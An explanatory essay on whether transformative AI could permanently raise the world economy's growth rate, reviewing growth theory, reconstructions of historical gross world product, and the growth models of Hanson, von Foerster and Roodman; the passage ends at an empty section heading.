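# Could transformative AI permanently change the growth rate of the world economy?

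## What would count as a break in the growth of the world economy?

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises from one year to the next. The International Monetary Fund put that rate at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 (Khaleej Times, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). These rates are high by historical standards. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings perhaps took thousands of years (Roodman, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, 2020). Growth sped up sharply after people took up farming and again after the Industrial Revolution. Economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could raise the rate once more, partly because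 they have different ideas of what such a change would be.

Growth compounds, so small differences in the growth rate become large differences in output over time. An economy's doubling time, the number of years it needs to double at its current growth rate g, is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, about 18 at 4%, and about 2.6 at 30%. Output rises almost elevenfold over an eighty-year lifetime at 3% growth, and by the same amount in nine years at 30%.

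### Level effects and growth effects

A technology can make the world much richer without changing how fast the economy grows. If an invention multiplied world output by ten overnight and growth then continued at 3% a year as before, economists would call this a level effect. A growth effect changes the growth rate itself. Suppose a second invention brought no immediate gain but permanently raised growth from 3% to 4%. An economy with the second invention would take about 238 years to catch up with one that had the first (the t for which (1.04/1.03)^t = 10), because it would gain only about 1% a year. If growth rose to 30% instead, the second economy would catch up in about ten years.

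The table shows world output as a multiple of its starting size.

| Years | 3% a year | Tenfold gain, then 3% | 4% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 13 | 1.5 | 14 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 44 | 7.1 | about 500,000 |
| 100 | 19 | 192 | 51 | about 250 billion |
| 240 | 1,205 | 12,050 | 12,250 | about 2 × 10²⁷ |

Growth of 30% would soon imply impossible levels of output. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of economic models, point out that basic physics rules out exponential growth forever. They take seriously the possibility that AI puts the economy on an exponential path for some time, until production runs into limits such as land or energy. A "permanent" change in the growth rate is therefore one that lasts until such limits bind.

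Level effects and growth effects can be impossible to tell apart while they are under way, because technologies take time to spread. If a tenfold gain in output arrived evenly over ten years, on top of ordinary growth of 3%, the economy would grow by about 30% a year and then return to 3%. During that decade, its statistics would match those of an economy whose growth rate had permanently risen to 30%. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three arguments for much faster growth, one of which is that rapid automation could bring a large surge in output that might be only temporary.

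### Explosive growth, and other kinds of break

The usual threshold for a dramatic change is growth of 30% a year, roughly ten times today's rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product (GWP) above that rate. Erdil and Besiroglu also require annual GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes a recovery from a crash. If a disaster halved world output and rebuilding raised it by 60% the year after, growth would exceed 30%, but output would still be a fifth below its old peak.

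The 30% threshold for "explosive" growth is a convention, and a much smaller change could still matter enormously. According to Trammell and Korinek, the Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to over 2%. A lasting rise from 3% to 10% would cut the economy's doubling time to about seven years, and would reasonably count as a break even though it falls short of the threshold.

The new rate does not have to be constant either. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises as the economy gets larger. Trammell and Korinek distinguish a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate keeps rising without limit, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. A Type II explosion can happen if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 23 years, the second takes eleven and a half and the third just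 under six, and any number of doublings fits within 46 years. The physical objection to endless growth applies more strongly here, so the realistic reading of such a model is that growth speeds up until something stops it.

A break could also be downward. Roodman allows that growth might slow markedly or reverse, and names climate change, nuclear winter and an engineered pandemic among the possible causes of large negative shocks. Growth could also slow without such a shock. Davidson finds it highly plausible that growth will stagnate this century, because slower population growth is likely to mean slower growth in the number of researchers. At 1% a year, the world economy would take about 70 years to double.

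This complicates the choice of a baseline for AI's effect. On the conventional view that Roodman sets out to test, world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, even without a disaster. If AI kept growth at 3%, it would have raised growth above that forecast, but a graph of gross world product would show no break.

GWP also has problems as a measure. Erdil and Besiroglu define output as what statistical agencies measure, provided that the agencies work at least as well as those of today's leading economies and take account of new products. Official statistics may not meet this standard. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, report work by Coyle and Poquiz on how gross domestic product (GDP), the national counterpart of GWP, misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. Trammell (2025)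 argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that we can infer little from economic theory alone about what would happen to measured GDP growth if machines took over all work and new kinds of goods also appeared. The world could change drastically while its measured growth rate changed much less. GWP remains the common measure because it has a long record and most of the competing claims are about it.

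### Inputs and what they produce

Models of growth treat an economy as a way of turning inputs into output. The usual inputs are labour (people's work) and capital (machines, buildings and equipment). In a bakery, these are the bakers and the ovens. Capital is an accumulable input because the world can invest part of its output in more machines, just as a bakery can buy more ovens with its takings. The human workforce is largely not accumulable. Davidson notes that fertility in developed countries has fallen since about 1880 even though incomes have risen, so more output has led to richer people rather than more people.

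Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs rise in the same proportion. Opening a second bakery with as many ovens and bakers as the first doubles the supply of bread, which economists call constant returns. Both bakeries can use the same recipe at once, so the recipe does not need to be doubled. If the recipe also improves, output more than doubles. Returns to scale are therefore increasing when ideas are counted as inputs.

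Recipes belong to what economists call total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined and serves as the usual measure of technology. If the same bakers and ovens turn out 10% more bread after somebody rearranges the kitchen, total factor productivity has risen by 10%. A common formula puts the pieces together:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, and doubling A as well quadruples it. Doubling capital alone adds only about 23%, because the same number of people have twice as many machines to run.

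How much an economy can gain by adding machines alone depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. Trammell and Korinek give the example of left and right shoes, where the elasticity is zero because nobody wants more left shoes than right shoes, however cheap left shoes become. Two brands of the same flour are close to the opposite extreme, because a baker buys whichever is cheaper.

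The dividing line is an elasticity of 1, the value in the formula above. At that value, adding machines can raise output without limit, though each one adds less than the last. Below 1, the scarcer input limits output. With an elasticity of 0.5, and with a third of income going to the owners of capital at the start, even an unlimited supply of machines could raise output by no more than half. Capital has earned about a third of income in developed countries, which leaves a labour share (the part of national income paid as wages) of about two thirds. For labour and capital as they are today, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in a later version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the elasticity at no more than 1. Much of the debate about AI and growth is about whether machines could raise it.

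### What the machines would have to be able to do

Some writers define "transformative" AI by its effect. In 2016 the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky proposed defining it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, in a draft report that Davidson cites, used the term for AI that makes GWP grow by about 20–30% a year. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a lower bar, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports as growth in total factor productivity of at least three to five times its historical average.

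The other way is to define transformative AI by what it can do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines it as a set of algorithms that let machines, unaided, perform every economically valuable task better than people. Agrawal and colleagues asked the contributors to their volume to imagine what Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called a "country of geniuses in a data center": millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually all intellectual fields and work 10 to 100 times faster. Trammell and Korinek's definition falls between the two approaches, because it includes both what machines can do and the effect on growth. They call AI transformative once it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth.

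If transformative AI means AI that multiplies the growth rate, then it would change the growth rate by definition, and asking whether it would do so teaches us nothing. To ask whether machines with certain abilities would have that effect, we need to describe those abilities without referring to growth. One such description is full automation, the state in which machines can do essentially all the work that people now do, including planning and research. It is then an open question whether full automation would make AI transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

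Roodman, who wrote his paper at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, frames the question in terms of what machines can do. People have already built engines that do the work of muscles and bones, and he suggests that within this century they may do the same for the mind. The resulting machines would resemble a human brain no more than a Boeing 747 resembles a seagull, yet they would surpass it in "formulating and executing effective plans in complex situations". His question depends on how well those plans work, not on whether the machines are conscious or think as people do. He writes that such a breakthrough could bring major harm as well as major benefits, and might permanently alter the rate at which the human system grows.

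An AI system that plans better than any person would still not amount to full automation. It might design a factory and then have to wait for people to pour the concrete. Economists call a necessary task or input that improves slowly, and so limits the whole, a bottleneck. Fast progress in some tasks cannot keep the whole economy accelerating while other essential tasks lag behind. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this as the reason Aghion and colleagues, in an earlier model of AI and growth, emphasized full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Better planning might help remove the remaining bottlenecks, for instance by designing better robots, but how much it would help is a separate question from how good the planning is.

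## How did the growth rate change in the past?

Governments began to measure national output systematically only in the twentieth century, so economists have to reconstruct all earlier figures for gross world product. They do this by multiplying estimated population by estimated output per person. Before about 1500, there is little evidence for population and almost none for output per person.

### Estimating output before there were statistics

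Most of the population figures go back to a few sources. Edward Deevey published a rough series in *Scientific American* in 1960 that starts at one million BC. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones covered the period since 10,000 BC in their *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). The economist Michael Kremer drew on both for a single series in 1993. For output, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two serious long-run series. One is by the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose book *The World Economy* gives totals back to the year 1. He relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500, so his agreement with other series is weak evidence that any of them is right.

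The other series comes from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), by the economic historian Bradford De Long. He took population from Kremer, but the Maddison figures then available began in 1820, so he inferred output per person for earlier years. Between 1820 and the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when the world was richer. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more output per person, in 1990 prices. De Long assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times, when most people lived close to subsistence and a surplus allowed them to raise more children. By this rule, output per person was about $340 when the population was not growing, and about $117 higher when it was growing by 0.1% a year.

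De Long then adjusted his estimates for new kinds of goods. He judged that about three-quarters of world spending went on things that did not exist in 1800, so he added a further fourfold rise in output per person since then. He calls this step somewhat arbitrary. World output rose 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment and 59-fold without it.

The table gives figures from his preferred series, which includes the allowance. The last column shows the doubling time they imply.

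| Year | People (millions) | Output per person (1990 dollars) | World output (billions) | Doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 93 | 0.37 | |
| 1 | 170 | 109 | 18.5 | 1,770 years |
| 1000 | 265 | 133 | 35.3 | 1,070 years |
| 1500 | 425 | 138 | 58.7 | 680 years |
| 1800 | 900 | 195 | 175 | 190 years |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 679 | 1,103 | 38 years |
| 2000 | 6,272 | 6,539 | 41,017 | 19 years |

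Before 1820, the output column adds almost no information to the population column, because De Long calculated output from population. The population figures are also doubtful. Most published estimates are similar, although one has about eight times as many people around 5000 BC as the others. De Long warns that agreement among estimates does not make them correct. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, concluded that most data on growth before modern times are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

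Quite small errors in population estimates can change the apparent pattern. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, pointed out that growth appears to speed up after the year 1 only if the population estimate for that year is accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. In Kremer's series, population doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and about every 1,130 years from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,030 years, which would mean that growth slowed down.

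The assumption about incomes is also disputed. An ancient historian argues in Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* that a good deal of historical evidence contradicts it. When De Long reprinted the paper in 2014 as *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]*, he wrote that it was due for an update because his thinking had changed on several issues.

Such errors are still too small to explain the largest changes in the growth rate. De Long's figures imply that world output doubled about every 900 years between the year 1 and 1500, and every 15 years between 1950 and 2000. If his figure for the year 1 were too high or too low by a factor of two, the earlier doubling time would be between 560 and 2,250 years, still far longer than 15. Growth before farming must also have been extremely slow on average. Even if the human population had grown 400,000-fold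 over the two million years before farming, a thousand times more than the usual estimates imply, it would have doubled only once every 107,000 years.

### Hanson's growth modes

Averages over centuries cannot show whether growth sped up gradually or in jumps. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed that it sped up in jumps. In his model, history consists of a few growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at one roughly constant rate. Unless otherwise dated, the figures below come from the May 2000 version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which was revised several times.

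Hanson started from De Long's preferred series but replaced its oldest part, which rested on Deevey's figures. He instead used two newer estimates, based partly on genetic evidence, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Together with the 4 million people alive in 10,000 BC, these imply that the population doubled about every 220,000 years at first and about every 250,000 years later, which is close to steady growth. But two estimates are very little evidence for a period that makes up more than 99% of the record. The geneticists whose work he used said only that they could not reject steady exponential growth.

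His simplest model adds up several economies, each growing at its own constant rate:

Y(t) = A₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Here Y is world output, t is time in years, each A is the initial size of one part of the economy, and each D is that part's doubling time. A small, fast-growing part has little effect on total output for a long time, but eventually makes up most of it. Suppose an old economy of 1,000 units doubles every 900 years and a new sector of one unit doubles every 15. After a century, the new sector is still less than a tenth of the total. It reaches half after about 150 years and nine-tenths after 200, when the whole economy is doubling about every 17 years.

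Hanson needed four such terms to fit the record well. Their doubling times were 230,000 years for hunting, 860 years for farming, 58 years for a period beginning around 1730, and 15 years for industry, which became the largest term in 1903. The 58-year term has no obvious counterpart in history. Hanson thought the fit needed it only because a simple sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

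He therefore tried a second way of combining an old mode x with a new mode y:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) combination, and the number a controls how suddenly one mode replaces the other. If a is 1, the formula is the simple sum. If a is very large, output equals whichever mode is bigger, so the growth rate switches at once when y overtakes x. The closer a is to zero, the longer the change takes. The economy's growth rate is always a weighted average of the two modes' rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode.

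With this formula, Hanson needed only three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output due to the mode | Value of a at its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The high value for farming means a sharp transition, in which farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, less than three of its doubling times. Hanson finds this reasonable because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise by the same amount, which is nearly 70 of its doubling times. He suggests that industry and the older economy helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

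Hanson reports an average error of 1.7% for this model and 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials. A hyperbola, a single curve that accelerates continuously, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. He fitted the curves to the logarithm of output, and the percentages seem to be errors on that scale, because no steadily rising curve could stay within 2% of a series in which output falls by 19% between 1100 and 1300. If so, a curve with an error of 1.7% around the year 1 misses world output by about 40%. All three percentages measure distance from De Long's reconstruction, so we can't use them to judge whether the reconstruction is right.

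### Why a faster mode might have to wait

The industrial economy must have started at some point, although a literal reading of the sum of exponentials implies that it always existed and was at first too small to notice. Roodman describes the model this way, with the beginnings of every later revolution already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. This would explain why the economy did not grow a hundred times faster earlier. But if we run the industrial term backwards from 1903 with a doubling time of 15 years, it shrinks to the output of about 50 people at subsistence in 1500, and to less than one person's before 1400.

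Hanson's preferred explanation is that a growth mode can start only once the economy reaches a minimum size, density or level of technology. He tentatively suggests that the industrial mode depends on networks of specialists who publish for one another. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was still taking about a century to double. A chemistry journal needs enough chemists to write and read it, and a small, poor economy cannot support that many. In another version of the idea, a larger economy makes more attempts to find a new way to grow. In either version, we would expect a new mode once the economy has grown to a certain size, which gave Hanson a way to estimate when the next might begin.

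### The next mode

The extrapolation depends on the next transition resembling earlier ones. Farming shortened the economy's doubling time from 224,000 years to 909, a factor of about 246, and industry shortened it to 6.3 years, a factor of about 144. Dividing 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by these factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson adds a third comparison from before the human economy. The size of the largest animal brains doubled about every 34 million years, roughly 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy, and a similar speedup now would give a doubling time of 2.1 weeks.

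An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow by a factor of almost seven million in a year. Hanson considered a case where such a growth mode first had a noticeable effect in 2041. If nothing stopped it, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Hanson has stated the forecast in several forms. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message to an online mailing list, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. His May 2000 paper gave a doubling time of weeks. The abstract of the December 2000 version gives "days, not years", and says that the record "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century. A later text of the paper, which Karnofsky quotes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, gives "roughly two weeks or less", so the change from weeks to days is mostly one of wording. The May paper says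 the world economy "will likely" see the change within a century, while the later text says only that it "could".

| Version | Next doubling time |
|---|---|
| June 1998 | 1 month to 4 years |
| May 2000, sum of exponentials | about 2.6 weeks to 4 years |
| May 2000, CES combination | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| December 2000 | days |
| 2008 | 1 week to 1 month |

The 2008 figure comes from Hanson's article *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum. He writes that the economy doubles about every 15 years and that a new mode would be 60 to 250 times faster, which gives a doubling time of about three weeks to three months. Getting a week to a month requires starting from the 6.3-year doubling time in the earlier paper.

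### Testing the argument

Hanson calls his estimate of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks "remarkably precise", but it rests on three ratios. Two compare one human economy with another, and the third compares an economy with the size of brains. Two or three similar ratios could easily be a coincidence. The sum of exponentials fits almost as well but does not show the same regularity. It splits the change from farming to industry into two steps, which shorten the doubling time by factors of about 15 and 4. If the next step were as small as the last, output would double every four years, or grow by about 19% a year. That is far above today's rate but below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

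Errors in the ancient data affect Hanson's forecasts much less than the way he divides history into modes does. If 100,000 people were alive two million years ago instead of 10,000, the doubling time of the hunting economy rises to about 376,000 years, and the shortest forecast falls from 1.3 weeks to 0.8.

The date of the industrial mode is odd too. By most accounts the Industrial Revolution began in the eighteenth century, but in the CES model industry does not overtake the older economy until 2020. Hanson accepts that this puts much of today's non-farming economy in the "old" mode. The late date may partly reflect the slow spread of industry from Britain to the rest of the world. When one mode overtakes another, the model's growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates, so the model predicts growth of about 5.7% a year in 2020, rising over time towards 11.6%. Actual growth was about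 3.5% in 2025. De Long's allowance for new goods would add about 0.7 percentage points a year if it continued, which would still leave growth well below the prediction. The world economy has not sped up as the model implied, and the forecast of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks depends on a 6.3-year doubling time that the economy has not yet reached.

Timing is the weakest part of the extrapolation. Hanson assumed that output would double as many times under industry as it had under an earlier mode before a new mode took over. The next mode should therefore have arrived in 1976 if industry matched farming, or in 1996 if it matched hunting. Both dates had already passed when he wrote, and both fall before the year in which industry was supposed to take over. The comparison with brains gives 2072. Counting only the doublings of the industrial term gives 2067, 2075 and 2120. In the 2008 article, Hanson described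 the next transition as apparently "already overdue", but the passed dates could equally mean that modes do not last for a similar number of doublings.

Hanson ran his own test by fitting both models to the data up to 1900 and using them to predict the next century. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would rise 35-fold, close to the 37-fold rise in De Long's series. That match depends on the series' allowance for new goods, without which the actual rise was about 19-fold. The CES model, which Hanson prefers, predicted only a 22-fold rise because it put the arrival of industry at about 2060. He concluded that the CES model estimates growth rates better than dates. Industry was well under way by 1900, so the test shows how well the models follow a growth mode that has already begun, not whether they can predict a new one.

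Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, checks his model against archaeological finds. The model implies that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was almost at full speed 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites stone-tipped spears some 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they fit other accounts of slow change equally well. Hanson also concedes that the data on these early periods are "pretty poor".

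Critics also question whether there were separate modes at all. Each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers, compared with two or three for a hyperbola, so we should expect a closer fit. Christiano argues that people take the three-mode model seriously mainly because of a popular sense that farming and industry were sudden revolutions. He adds that the model fits terribly after 1500, the period with the best data. Roodman, also commenting on Garfinkel's essay, notes that Hanson did not specify how random shocks affect growth, which makes it hard to say rigorously that one model fits better than another. Roodman knows of no simple theory that produces growth in episodes, but he still finds it quite plausible that growth speeds up in this way. Garfinkel calls Hanson's model the neatest alternative to continuous acceleration, but he thinks it more likely that growth within each earlier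 era was very irregular and stayed below some rough ceiling. If so, there may be no steady rates to compare.

Hanson defends his forecast by arguing that history offers few other guides to such an event. In the 2008 article he writes that we would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the patterns we see. He adds in the paper that a forecast of industrial growth would have seemed just as fantastic to people in a farming economy. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the forecast only because it sounds absurd, but it does not make an extrapolation from two or three ratios any more reliable. Karnofsky takes a similar view. He sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern, but considers the extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do.

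The more modest part of Hanson's argument does not depend on the precise numbers. If output in the next mode doubled only every two years, about fifty times more slowly than in his headline forecast, it would still grow by about 41% a year. Even if that mode lasted for twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would end after forty years, with output about a million times larger.

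## Does the long record predict another acceleration?

Hanson read the historical record as a few separate jumps in the growth rate. Other researchers fit a single curve to it, in which growth keeps speeding up because a larger population or economy grows faster. If such a curve is right, another acceleration would not require a new growth mode, and extrapolating the curve puts that acceleration only decades away.

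### A curve that reaches infinity

The physicist Heinz von Foerster proposed a curve of this kind for world population in 1960, in an article in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Roodman writes their equation in a general form:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the population or the economy, s is a constant, and B is the scale effect, which determines how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, y grows by the same percentage every year. If B is 1, doubling y doubles its growth rate. Growth is superexponential whenever B is above 0.

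A quantity that follows this equation with a positive B reaches infinity at a definite date. If T is that date, the size at any earlier time t is:

y = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and y grows without limit, which is the Type II explosion described earlier. If B is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If B is 0.55, each takes about 68% as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take about 3.2 times as long as the first.

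Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. B was very close to 1, which means that the population doubled each time the years left until T halved. They put T at Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take about five and a half years. The choice of day was probably a joke, because it was von Foerster's 115th birthday, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that he did not really believe the population would become infinite.

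The table sets their formula beside the population figures in Roodman's data.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 |

For three decades the formula predicted world population well, and if anything its predictions were too low. In the 1970s and 1980s it was closer to the truth than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Umpleby's website lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell below the formula's predictions only from about 1993.

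The predicted date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that population growth was fastest in the early 1960s, just after the article appeared (UA.News, *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*). The average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 (Rhein-Zeitung, *Weltbevölkerungstag*). The economist Javier Birchenall thinks the mathematics was sound and the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a universal law (quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung). Despite that mistake, the formula fit two thousand years of data well and its forecasts were good for thirty years.

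### Why a larger world might grow faster

Von Foerster's group suggested that, unlike other species, people communicate and so can work together against nature instead of only competing for food. Kremer gave a more precise economic reason in the 1993 paper that contains his population series. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, a population twice as large has twice as many ideas a year. Everyone can use each idea, just as both bakeries could use one recipe, so technology improves twice as fast.

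Kremer combined this with an assumption De Long also used, that people close to subsistence raise more children when they have a surplus. Better technology therefore raised the population until income per person returned to its earlier level, and population grew as fast as technology allowed. Together, the two steps imply that a population twice as large has twice the growth rate, which is von Foerster's equation with B equal to 1. From population figures up to 1960, Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error (the typical size of the statistical error) of 0.11.

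This explanation requires a loop in which ideas raise output, output raises population, and population raises the number of ideas, so the acceleration could stop if the loop broke. Davidson argues that the fall in fertility that began in developed countries around 1880 broke it. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year since about 1900, as we would expect if the loop had stopped working there. World population growth kept speeding up for several more decades because birth rates fell later elsewhere.

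### Roodman's model

Roodman applied the same idea to GWP. Its growth rate first exceeded 0.03% a year in about 5000 BC, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the second tenfold rise took far less time than the first. If the third rise is faster still, growth will reach 30% within a few decades. Roodman wanted to know how much confidence this extrapolation deserves once we allow for chance. His paper, written in June 2020 and posted as a preprint in May 2026, uses data through 2019.

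In simplified form, his equation is:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is GWP. The estimated constant δ is negative and represents depreciation, such as buildings decaying and people forgetting knowledge. The shocks represent events like epidemics. An epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, so a single shock might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Kremer's statistical method did not account for how shocks build up between observations.

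The model starts from each observed value of GWP and assigns probabilities to the possible values of the next. Roodman then finds the values of s, B, δ and the typical size of the shocks that make the actual record most likely. His preferred sample begins in 10,000 BC, because he thinks language changed how ideas spread and that the same parameter values may not fit the periods before and after it. After 1950 he uses one figure per decade, because short-term fluctuations in annual data could make the scale effect look too small.

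In this preferred fit, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of world output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%, before depreciation. If the model runs forward many times from 2019, half of the simulated futures reach infinite output by 2047. The result depends on the sample:

| Data used | Scale effect B | Median year of infinite output | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
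| From 1,000,000 BC, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
| From 1,000,000 BC, one per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| From 10,000 BC, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
| From 10,000 BC, one per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |

Using annual figures for the recent past, instead of one per decade, moves the forecast date by 19 or 26 years. Errors in the ancient data affect it much less. When Roodman multiplied or divided the oldest figures by about 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, the preferred date moved only to 2043 or 2050. Doubts about early statistics are therefore not the main reason to distrust the forecast.

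The preferred fit also implies a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite. That figure assumes that the equation is right and will stay right, so it is not evidence of whether the equation still applies.

### Where the model fails

In one test, Roodman generated artificial histories from the equation with a known scale effect and checked whether his method could recover that effect. It did, and its estimates had a spread of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method. This shows that the method works well when history follows the equation.

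The data fit the model only roughly. If the model were correct, each new observation would be equally likely to fall high or low in its predicted range, regardless of where the previous one fell. Instead, the errors come in runs. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 fall progressively higher in their predicted ranges, and those from 1960 onwards fall progressively lower. The pattern is clearer when Roodman fits the model only to the data available before each observation. Growth during the industrial revolution is then higher than predicted, and growth since 1960 is lower.

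We can see the recent failure by putting actual output into his preferred equation and leaving out the shocks.

| Period | Growth rate from the equation at the start | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970s | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 1980s | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990s | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| 2000s | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.2% | 3.6% |

World output rose almost ninefold over these six decades. According to the equation, the annual growth rate should have more than tripled, but it was lower at the end than at the beginning. By 2019 the equation implied growth of more than 7% a year, while actual growth was 2.9%. The equation gives a date as early as 2047 because it uses the higher rate. If growth started at 2.9% with the same scale effect, output would reach infinity in about 63 years, around 2082.

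The forecast date has also moved later as new data have arrived. Roodman's data up to 2000 gave a median date of 2031, 31 years away. His data up to 2019 gave 2047, still 28 years away. De Long's data up to 2000 gave 2022. Roodman's forecast stayed about thirty years ahead for two decades, so it is probably missing something about the present.

The model does worse on other measures of progress. When fitted to world output per person from 10,000 BC, it implies that output per person would typically have reached infinity by about 6800 BC. Incomes hardly changed for thousands of years and then rose suddenly, and a single smooth equation cannot easily produce both. When fitted to population up to 2019, the model gives a median date of 2175 for reaching infinity and a scale effect of 0.56, about half of what Kremer found, presumably because the newer data include the worldwide fall in birth rates.

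The model has a different problem when the data start a million years ago. Output begins so low that depreciation usually outpaces investment, and humanity has a 98% chance in the model of never taking off. Roodman suggests that we may be the lucky case, since nobody would be studying growth in a world where it never took off. His other explanation is that the model is badly incomplete, which he says it surely is.

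### One curve or one big change?

Besides doubting the early data, Garfinkel questions whether growth rises with the size of the economy. The strongest evidence that it does comes from the few centuries around the industrial revolution. A long period of slow, uneven growth followed by one large increase would produce much the same evidence. On that reading, the industrial revolution had its own causes, and we can't infer from it that growth will speed up whenever the economy gets bigger.

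Roodman's own series gives this objection some support. World output grew by about 0.13% a year in the last thousand years BC, and by only 0.04% a year in the following thousand, although the economy was larger. Between 1500 and 1700 it grew by about 0.19% a year, about one and a half times as fast as in the last thousand years BC. A scale effect of 0.55 implies that it should have grown about four times as fast, since output in 1500 was twelve times its level in 1000 BC. These comparisons rest on poor data and could be wrong in either direction, but they do not show a steady acceleration before 1700.

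Regional data could in principle distinguish between the two readings. The Americas had little contact with Eurasia before 1500, so they could serve as a second test case. Roodman considered such a test but decided against it because the American series is too short and uncertain, and Eurasia makes up most of the world total.

### The outlook without another feedback loop

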